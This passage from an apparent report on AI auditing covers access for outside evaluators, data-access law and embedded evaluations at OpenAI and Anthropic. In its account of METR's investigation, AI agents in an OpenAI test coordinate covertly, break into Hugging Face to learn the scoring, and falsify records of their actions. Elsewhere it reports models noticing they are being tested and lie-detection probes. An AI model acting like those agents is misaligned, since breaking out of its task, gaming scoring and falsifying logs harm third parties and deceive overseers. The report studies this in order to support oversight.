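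For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing records of four open models with between 24 billion and 72 billion weights. The models had been instructed either to answer truthfully or to lie about simple factual statements. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Its AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 records and no access to the layers, 0.92 with only 100 records and access to one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 records and access to one layer. The value of access also depended on the model. From the replies alone, the AUC was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma.

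The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training, such as a model pretending not to know something after a user stated a harmful purpose. Even with the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, more access made the probes slightly worse, perhaps because they had learned details specific to their training examples. Auditors seldom know what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to what they could achieve.

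The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with only five inputs each, so those results may not hold for a large model. Better auditing methods might do more with the same resources, which makes the results lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve. Other features of the simulations favoured the auditor. The charts show the best of the 64 runs, and the probes learned from examples with known answers, which an auditor would rarely have. These examples included more than a thousand practice models in each of the first two tasks. The experiment did not cover training data or documents.

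### Which access for which question

These results help reconcile Casper and colleagues' argument with the success of black-box audits such as *Gender Shades*. The products' outputs were enough to show that they made more errors for some groups than for others, but not to explain why.

Obermeyer and colleagues needed outcome records to find out whether a score reflected how ill patients were. An auditor who suspects that a developer is faking answers, or that a model has dangerous abilities its training has hidden, needs access to the model's internals more.

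A law that required only "white-box access" could leave some auditors without the data they need. Someone auditing a hiring tool might receive billions of weights but no records of which applicants the employer had rejected. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify the access, data and computing power for each kind of audit. They also suggest that companies and auditors could agree to substitute one for another. A company that refused to share a model's internals could offer free queries instead, which would suit a fairness audit but would be useless for detecting swapped answers.

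### Why companies refuse

Companies resist deeper access mainly because they want to protect trade secrets, personal data and security. Anyone who copied a language model's weights could run the model without paying to train it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Training data and usage logs can contain private information, including what people have told a chatbot in confidence.

Even black-box access has risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to work out details of a closed model, extract parts of its training data, or train a cheaper imitation.

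In response, Casper and colleagues propose safeguards. An auditor could develop tests on a mock version of the model, and the company could then run them on its own servers so that the weights never leave. Amsterdam used a simple form of this arrangement when it ran reporters' tests on applicants' data that it could not share. For full access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do when they visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements could bind AI auditors, as they already bind financial auditors.

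Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire employees. This argument is persuasive when applied to a few auditors under contract, but less so when applied to thousands of independent researchers. Some companies now give outside organisations access close to that of their staff. Remote access is also not fully secure yet, because an outsider could use some combinations of a model's internal values to reconstruct its weights.

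Companies' reasons for restricting access are strongest for model weights and private conversations, and much weaker for summary information such as failure rates. An outsider with good access might also find something embarrassing, which gives companies another motive to restrict it, though they are less likely to mention this one.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Outsiders who study only what a company's users see may still need permission to collect it. In 2020 researchers at New York University, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they had seen each one. Facebook's public library of political adverts left out most information about whom advertisers had targeted. The researchers' project, the Ad Observatory, published what the volunteers collected.

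Facebook told the researchers to stop that October, shortly before the presidential election. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from the advert library and from CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts.

Facebook said the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose adverts were public. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and said it did not collect users' posts or information about their friends. The FTC then told Facebook that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research, and Facebook conceded that the settlement had not required it to disable the accounts.

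Facebook had reason to be wary, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which led to the settlement, began with an academic who had collected data about users' friends. But Facebook could have examined the extension's code, as Mozilla did, before disabling the accounts.

Platforms have since closed official routes to their data too. X, formerly Twitter, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

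### Lawsuits and visa bans

Some companies have taken critics to court. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of breaking its terms of service by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and concluded that X was trying to punish the group for what it had said.

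X also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had published screenshots of big brands' adverts next to pro-Nazi posts. X said Media Matters had engineered the pairings by following only extremists and advertisers and then refreshing the page until they appeared. OpenAI made a similar complaint about NPR's test of chatbots, in a statement to reporters. In both cases, one example is enough to show that something can happen. But Media Matters had to defend itself in court, and it laid off staff in 2024, partly because of its legal costs.

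Governments can also act against evaluators. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the heads of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the Global Disinformation Index and the German group HateAid. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and lives legally in the United States, sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

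These people are mainly campaigners who want platforms to remove more content. But their groups also publish research on what platforms show people, so the bans give foreign researchers working in the United States a reason to avoid the subject.

### A safe harbour for testing AI

AI companies' terms of service also restrict outside research. In 2024 the leading companies banned users from trying to get round a model's safeguards, as many safety tests do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research.

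Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, showed that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce scenes from films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or a refund, which cost him hundreds of dollars. It also changed its terms to threaten people who knowingly used its product to infringe copyright. Midjourney has a legitimate interest in stopping piracy, but the new terms also deter people from testing whether its product copies artists' work.

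Longpre and colleagues say that fear of losing an account leads researchers to delay work, choose safer subjects or share results only with friends. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, so it does not show how common the problem is. It also leaves out people who avoided the research entirely because of the risks, so it could understate the harm.

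Under one proposal, companies would promise good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the only one to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

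One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that a company could still act against anyone who broke the rules, and that universities or non-profits could vet researchers beforehand and take responsibility for misuse. Vetting would make abuse easier to trace, but it would favour people with the right affiliations over people such as Southen, who was not an academic.

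A company's promise cannot protect researchers from prosecution, which is a real risk for anyone testing whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures. It also does not give them deeper access to a model.

Few companies had adopted a safe harbour when the paper came out. Of the seven it surveyed, only Cohere received full marks for one. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. Anthropic and Meta protected mainly conventional security research, such as work on unauthorised access to accounts, and reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Anthropic later began paying invited testers to find jailbreaks, which is useful, but the company still decides who takes part and what they look for.

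*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by several of the same authors, covers how people report flaws in AI models. Software security has standard forms and channels for reporting faults, but people who find flaws in AI models often do not know whom to tell. The paper proposes a standard report, company programmes that accept all kinds of flaws, and a central body to pass reports on. A central body would help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a company might otherwise fix its own model while its competitors remained exposed.

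### A legal right to data

Longpre and colleagues' proposals depend on companies agreeing to them, but Raji wanted the law to provide access. Under a plan described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), a regulator such as the FTC would obtain data from companies and share it with certified outside auditors. The United States has not adopted the plan, but the EU has created a similar system for the largest online platforms and search engines.

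Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data. One covers public data, such as posts anyone can read. Both academics and researchers at non-profit groups can use this route, according to *Researchers’ access to data*, a guide by the Romanian regulator ANCOM.

The other route covers data that only the company holds, and is open only to "vetted researchers". According to the European Commission (2025), they must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks in the EU or what companies do about them, and publish their results free of charge. They must also disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests. Newspapers and most campaign groups therefore cannot use this route on their own.

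The Commission adopted detailed rules in July 2025, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025), and applications opened that October. They work as follows:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator.
2. The regulator in the EU country where the platform is based has 80 working days to check the application and prepare a formal request to the company. Many of the largest platforms are based in Ireland.
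3. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative. Tech Policy Press notes that this stage can take up to 30 days and that the company can also ask for mediation.
4. The regulator decides how the researcher will get the data. The company can propose conditions, but the Commission's rules do not oblige the regulator to accept them.

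Meta's election studies had none of these protections. Meta decided which academics' requests for data to grant, whereas under Article 40 a regulator decides. A company can still object on grounds of trade secrets or security, but it has to justify the objection to the regulator.

By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 applications but none had received any data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). An application filed on the first day could have completed the two timed stages by about the end of March. A Commission official said the process was improving, and on 19 May the European Commission (2026) met platforms and national regulators to help launch the first requests. Some delay is normal for a new system, but it is a problem for researchers who need data on a particular election.

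In December 2025 the Commission enforced the route for public data by fining X €120 million, partly because X's terms forbade even eligible researchers to collect public data automatically. The fine also covered X's misleading blue ticks and inadequate library of adverts. It is a small part of the €870 million in fines the Commission has imposed under the Act, as Scott (2026) reports in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*. The Commission is now reviewing how well the Act works, including the role of outside groups in enforcing it.

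### Article 40 and chatbots

The EU's AI Act gives researchers and campaign groups no comparable right to data, as *Addressing the regulatory gap* points out. Researchers studying a hiring tool or a welfare model therefore still depend on the company, the deployer or a public-records request for data.

The gap has narrowed for ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers's (2026) summary of the Digital Services Act. The Act has no separate category for AI services, and ChatGPT can search the web. Companies have four months after designation to comply, so researchers should be able to request data from OpenAI under Article 40 from around December 2026.

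This could answer questions that outside testers cannot. For example, only Anthropic could calculate how often users ask Claude whom to vote for, but a vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for the records needed to calculate a European figure for ChatGPT. OpenAI might object that the designation does not cover conversations without a web search, and regulators would then have to decide how much of ChatGPT it covers.

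### The UK institute's access

Government testers can also depend on companies' goodwill. The UK AI Security Institute's agreements with developers are voluntary, and Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. Some people in Britain feared that only the American government would now be able to examine such models.

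Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions when the story came out. If the report is right, the companies may have been willing to share the models, and the obstacle was the White House's request.

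The institute has kept some access. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a test of how well two OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network. It ran them with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. That month it also reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, the model's reasoning included the possibility that its behaviour was being tested. The institute could find this out because it had the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

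## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Running a model with its safeguards off, as the UK institute did with GPT-6 Astra, shows what the model can do but little about how OpenAI trained it, how staff use it, or what they do when something goes wrong. Embedded evaluators try to find out by working inside the company, where they can read internal records and question employees. In exchange, they give up some independence by accepting the company's terms, which usually let the company cut confidential information from anything they publish.

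### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test found a way to communicate with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

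OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the design of the test had contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added the last.

METR had earlier proposed also examining whether an incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left these out, along with the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. Most of these topics are relevant to deciding whether OpenAI was at fault.

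Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the review to 7–13 July. METR said the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records it read dated from 7 July or later. Either way, METR could not investigate the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May, or their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators could not put questions to the main model involved, which OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing the model. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request records and wait for OpenAI to supply them. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

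OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR could say whether cuts had affected its conclusions, and it reported no important cuts beyond those noted in the text.

### What METR could still establish

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because a fault in the test had given them an impossible task. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about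 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Nobody could have learned this by testing a finished product. METR needed the agents' messages and written reasoning, which OpenAI held.

METR also needed more than one visit. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Outsiders can seldom check whether a company has given them a fair selection of its records. METR could do so only because OpenAI extended a visit planned for two days.

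The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Some of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. METR spot-checked the model's work, found errors, and expects that others remain. This is a greater concern for the account of the agents' motives, which takes judgement, than for a count of messages.

METR's investigators also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the wish to keep a company's goodwill can affect a report even when the company makes no threats.

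### The September pledges

METR had worked under tighter control weeks before the attack. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes and criticises the passage containing this commitment. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

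Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker promise than the chief executives made, because a company can work with an evaluator without giving it anything like an employee's access.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is too generous because, as Gyges points out, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

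### Five conditions

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, as well as people who work for METR and Transluce, another non-profit evaluator. The letter welcomed the companies' pledges and set five conditions for making them credible:

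1. **Independence.** The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest. The AI company does not own or govern it, has no other significant business with it, and does not make payment depend on the findings.
2. **A range of evaluators.** Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
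3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue even if they embarrass the company.
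5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as the senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff one to one. The company can withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers or other third parties.

Several of the signatories are embedded evaluators or want to be, so they would benefit from better terms. The conditions are still reasonable. METR's worry about future invitations is a good argument for the fourth condition, and its need for a fuller set of transcripts is a good one for the fifth.

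The conditions do not specify how often evaluators should report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later by the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It says the assessments should begin with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended.

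### The negotiations over publication

Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. The two sides discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring embedded evaluators from working for another company at the same time.

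The fear is reasonable, because someone who has watched a leading company train a model knows things its competitors would pay a great deal for, and both companies may soon sell shares to the public. But employees are less likely to speak candidly about a problem in front of a minder. A ban on working at two companies would also force a small field to divide up its experts, and an evaluator who has seen only one company has nothing to compare it with.

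OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers routinely accept such delays, but a delay needs a deadline. Otherwise, the company can postpone publication by postponing the repair.

A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. METR's work at Anthropic soon provided an example.

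### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees moved into its offices and received company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

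Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it would lose business if its findings put customers off the technology. METR, by contrast, is a non-profit whose policy is to refuse payment for such assessments.

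Two METR reports, published 16 days apart, show what the new arrangement changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms. They read only Anthropic's internal report on the risks of its models, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

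On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which it had much deeper access. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that this had happened, and it published a table describing, as far as it could, the important evidence it left out.

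Anthropic gave up its veto, but readers saw less of the evidence. This may have an innocent explanation. The earlier reviewers had seen little that was secret, so Anthropic had little to remove. The amount redacted also depends on the subject. Details of how a company uses AI to improve AI are worth much more to its rivals than a record of how some agents cheated on a test, which may be why METR's August report on OpenAI lost less to redaction. A subject of great public interest can also be commercially valuable, and then an evaluator with deep access will know a lot that it cannot publish.

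### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations.

Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to control them. They will examine training, testing and internal use, and ask whether OpenAI could detect such an attempt from a model's written reasoning.

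**METR** will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can decide what to look for.

**Transluce** will spend six weeks, starting in early December, checking whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating.

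Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be very useful, but it is closer to internal research than to outside scrutiny.

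The other three accept limits on what they can publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, so under Transluce's terms METR could not have published much of what it found in August.

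Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. According to terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence but cannot demand a redaction just because a finding makes it look bad.

### Does this meet the pledge?

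The programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

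The restriction on conversations is probably the most damaging, because evaluators can ask for a document only if they know or suspect it exists. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". The academics in Meta's 2020 election studies faced the same problem.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessment, said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The reply is partly persuasive, since OpenAI was doing all this voluntarily, and Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up early in 2027. But Anthropic had given METR more access a month earlier, despite the same lack of standards.

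Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to keep its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The programme plausibly meets those commitments, which are much less demanding than the pledge.

### The terms against the five conditions

The table compares three of the arrangements with the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions.

| Condition | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | Transluce at OpenAI, from December |
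|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No payment; free use of models worth about $400,000; OpenAI's feedback led to some changes of emphasis and tone | No company veto over conclusions | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part |
| Range of evaluators | METR, with one researcher from Redwood Research | SecureBio and Accenture also work with Anthropic | One of four organisations; right to publish disagreements with the other three undisclosed |
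| Transparency | Company could redact any non-public information; METR could describe the terms | Company could redact any non-public information; METR could say when this affected its findings | Company can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models; a board committee gets the full report |
| Protection from retaliation | METR considered the effect of its report on future invitations | Anthropic can end the access, and acknowledges that no settled system of funding exists | Disputes can go to the board committee; protection from lawsuits and future funding undisclosed |
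| Access | Records on request; nine researchers; no use of the main model | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |

None of the three meets all five conditions. They do best on payment and on the right to describe their own limits. Transluce, for example, will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is a safeguard because readers can see which requests a company refused, although they still can't tell what those requests would have revealed.

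Outside evaluators are least protected against retaliation. A company can punish an evaluator by hiring a different one the next year, as factories in Gujarat could with their pollution auditors, without having to sue it or demand its money back.

### Common terms and levels of assurance

Evaluators have begun to standardise how they describe these arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. METR and SecureBio are also early users, according to the forum's letter. If every evaluator reported its terms in the same way, readers could compare them without searching announcements and news stories, and evaluators could cite a common minimum when refusing bad terms. But evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily, and the forum concedes that someone still needs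 to enforce conditions like these.

Findings from audits conducted on acceptable terms can still deserve different degrees of confidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 plan for inspecting leading AI companies, former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to rate that confidence. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

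METR's August investigation belongs near the bottom of that scale. It lasted six days, and METR had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, although it noticed no sign of redaction. Most of the transcripts also seemed to lack a small part of the agent's activity. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic could support more confidence, since a company would find it harder to hide something from people who are there every day, but that confidence would still fall far short of the top level while Anthropic can choose what the evaluators see. The scale is useful for distinguishing the claim that an evaluator found no deception from the claim that it would have found any that existed.

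### Risks that nobody is there to examine

Critics also object that embedded evaluators look at a narrow set of risks. OpenAI's four assessors are all studying whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice. SecureBio specialises in biological risks. None of OpenAI's four assessors has announced plans to examine whether ChatGPT treats men and women differently, how much electricity its training uses, or what the people who label its data earn. Developers already say little about these subjects in their release reports.

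This is a fair criticism of how companies have used embedding so far, and they could address it by inviting different people. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the electricity bills as easily as the agents' transcripts. The forum's second condition is to have evaluators across "a range of priority risk areas", but it doesn't specify who sets the priorities. Companies currently set them by choosing whom to admit. The Center for Democracy and Technology thought New York's hiring audits were too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and an embedded evaluation could have the same problem even with deep access.

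Embedding could also draw money and attention away from other kinds of scrutiny. Transluce and the letter's signatories warn against treating embedding as a substitute for public transparency or for wider access for independent researchers. Admitting six people under contract does not help someone like Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended.

### Conclusions without evidence

A more basic objection is that access is of limited use if the public never gets the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, made a version of this argument in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but there are none for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that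 does well on a test of its behaviour may simply have learned to do well on such tests. To develop better standards, researchers need to see and argue over the evidence itself, not just an evaluator's opinion.

In its November study, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they could not check it the way researchers had checked ProPublica's COMPAS data.

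Readers therefore have to trust METR, and Gyges thinks they should not. He argues that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. He may be right about the rules, but it would be hard to find an evaluator without such ties, because most people who understand these models well enough to assess them know people who build them. Publishing more of the evidence would help more than finding one, since others could then catch a lenient judgement.

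Access also does not guarantee that a test is sound. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and the ability to repeat their tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Another team could not repeat METR's August analysis without OpenAI's records, and METR could not rerun some of its own earlier experiments on the full set of transcripts.

### What outsiders cannot check from outside

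Supporters of embedding answer that the alternative is usually no outside evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The danger during that time depends partly on the model's permissions and who is watching it, and a tester with only the finished model cannot see either.

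Apollo sells monitoring software and hopes to do more embedded work, so it benefits if people accept this argument, but the events of 2026 support the argument. OpenAI itself disclosed the message board, in a presentation on 5 August. Without METR's report, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what the agents were trying to do, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the story sounded.

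Despite the missing evidence, METR's conclusions about Anthropic raised concern over how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and prompted calls for new regulation, as NPR reported. If Anthropic had published the same conclusions about itself, people might have taken them for marketing.

The case for embedding is therefore strongest for claims that depend on private records, such as what happened during training or how staff responded to a warning. It is weak for questions that outsiders can already test, such as whether a chatbot gives the right voting deadline, because an evaluator who accepts redactions to answer them gives up independence and gains very little. Even where the case is strong, companies could limit what is lost to redaction. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the evidence could speed up rival developers, a reason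 that weakens as rivals catch up. The letter's third condition is a time limit on the redaction process. A company could go further and release the redacted evidence after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors but other researchers could still use it to check METR's conclusions.

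## Who must answer for an evaluation's findings

METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, but it cannot make Anthropic act on them. That takes someone with power over the company, such as its board, a regulator or a court.

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens called such a body a "forum" in his 2007 definition of accountability. A forum can question the actor and judge its explanation, and the actor may face consequences. Courts can be forums, and so can managers, elected councils and professional bodies. Much of what companies call accountability does not meet this definition. A company that publishes a report on its own AI has explained itself, but readers have no right to question the company and usually no means of punishing it.

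### Three ways to examine hiring software

Amazon abandoned a program it had built to score job applications after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The staff who built the program had to answer to managers who could question them and cancel their work, so the case met every part of Bovens's definition. But the managers answered to nobody outside the company for their decision, and could have kept the program without the public hearing of it. The case, which made headlines in 2018, was an exception according to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, because companies seldom disclose what their internal reviews find or whether anyone acted on the findings.

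In ORCAA's commissioned audit, HireVue answered mainly to itself, because it controlled the report and decided what to fix. Employers who bought HireVue's software could also have held the company to account by no longer using it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an outside campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, which HireVue could not ignore because it can investigate companies and take them to court. Birhane and colleagues point out that HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after this complaint. The timing does not prove that the complaint caused the changes, since HireVue was also dealing with bad press and ORCAA's audit.

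| Arrangement | Who hears the finding | Who can demand an explanation | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Managers, sometimes the board | Managers and the board | Managers and the board |
| Commissioned audit | The company, and anyone the company or a law admits | The company; a regulator if a law requires the audit | The company; each customer for its own use |
| Outside audit | Anyone who reads it | Nobody, unless a regulator, court or legislature takes it up | The company, the deployer, or a court or regulator with the power |

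Officials at public bodies that deploy a system also answer to elected representatives. The Amsterdam official who stopped Smart Check, for example, had to explain the project to the city council.

### What happened after 341 audits

Birhane and colleagues tried to work out which audits lead to change. They collected 341 academic studies, about two-thirds from five years of computing conference proceedings and most of the rest from a search of a large library of computing papers for words such as "bias" and "assurance". They also chose a few prominent examples from each of six fields outside academia: law firms, consultancies, audits published by companies, journalism (such as ProPublica and The Markup), campaign groups and government. They then searched the audits and news stories for documented effects, using a broad definition that included even press coverage of an overlooked harm.

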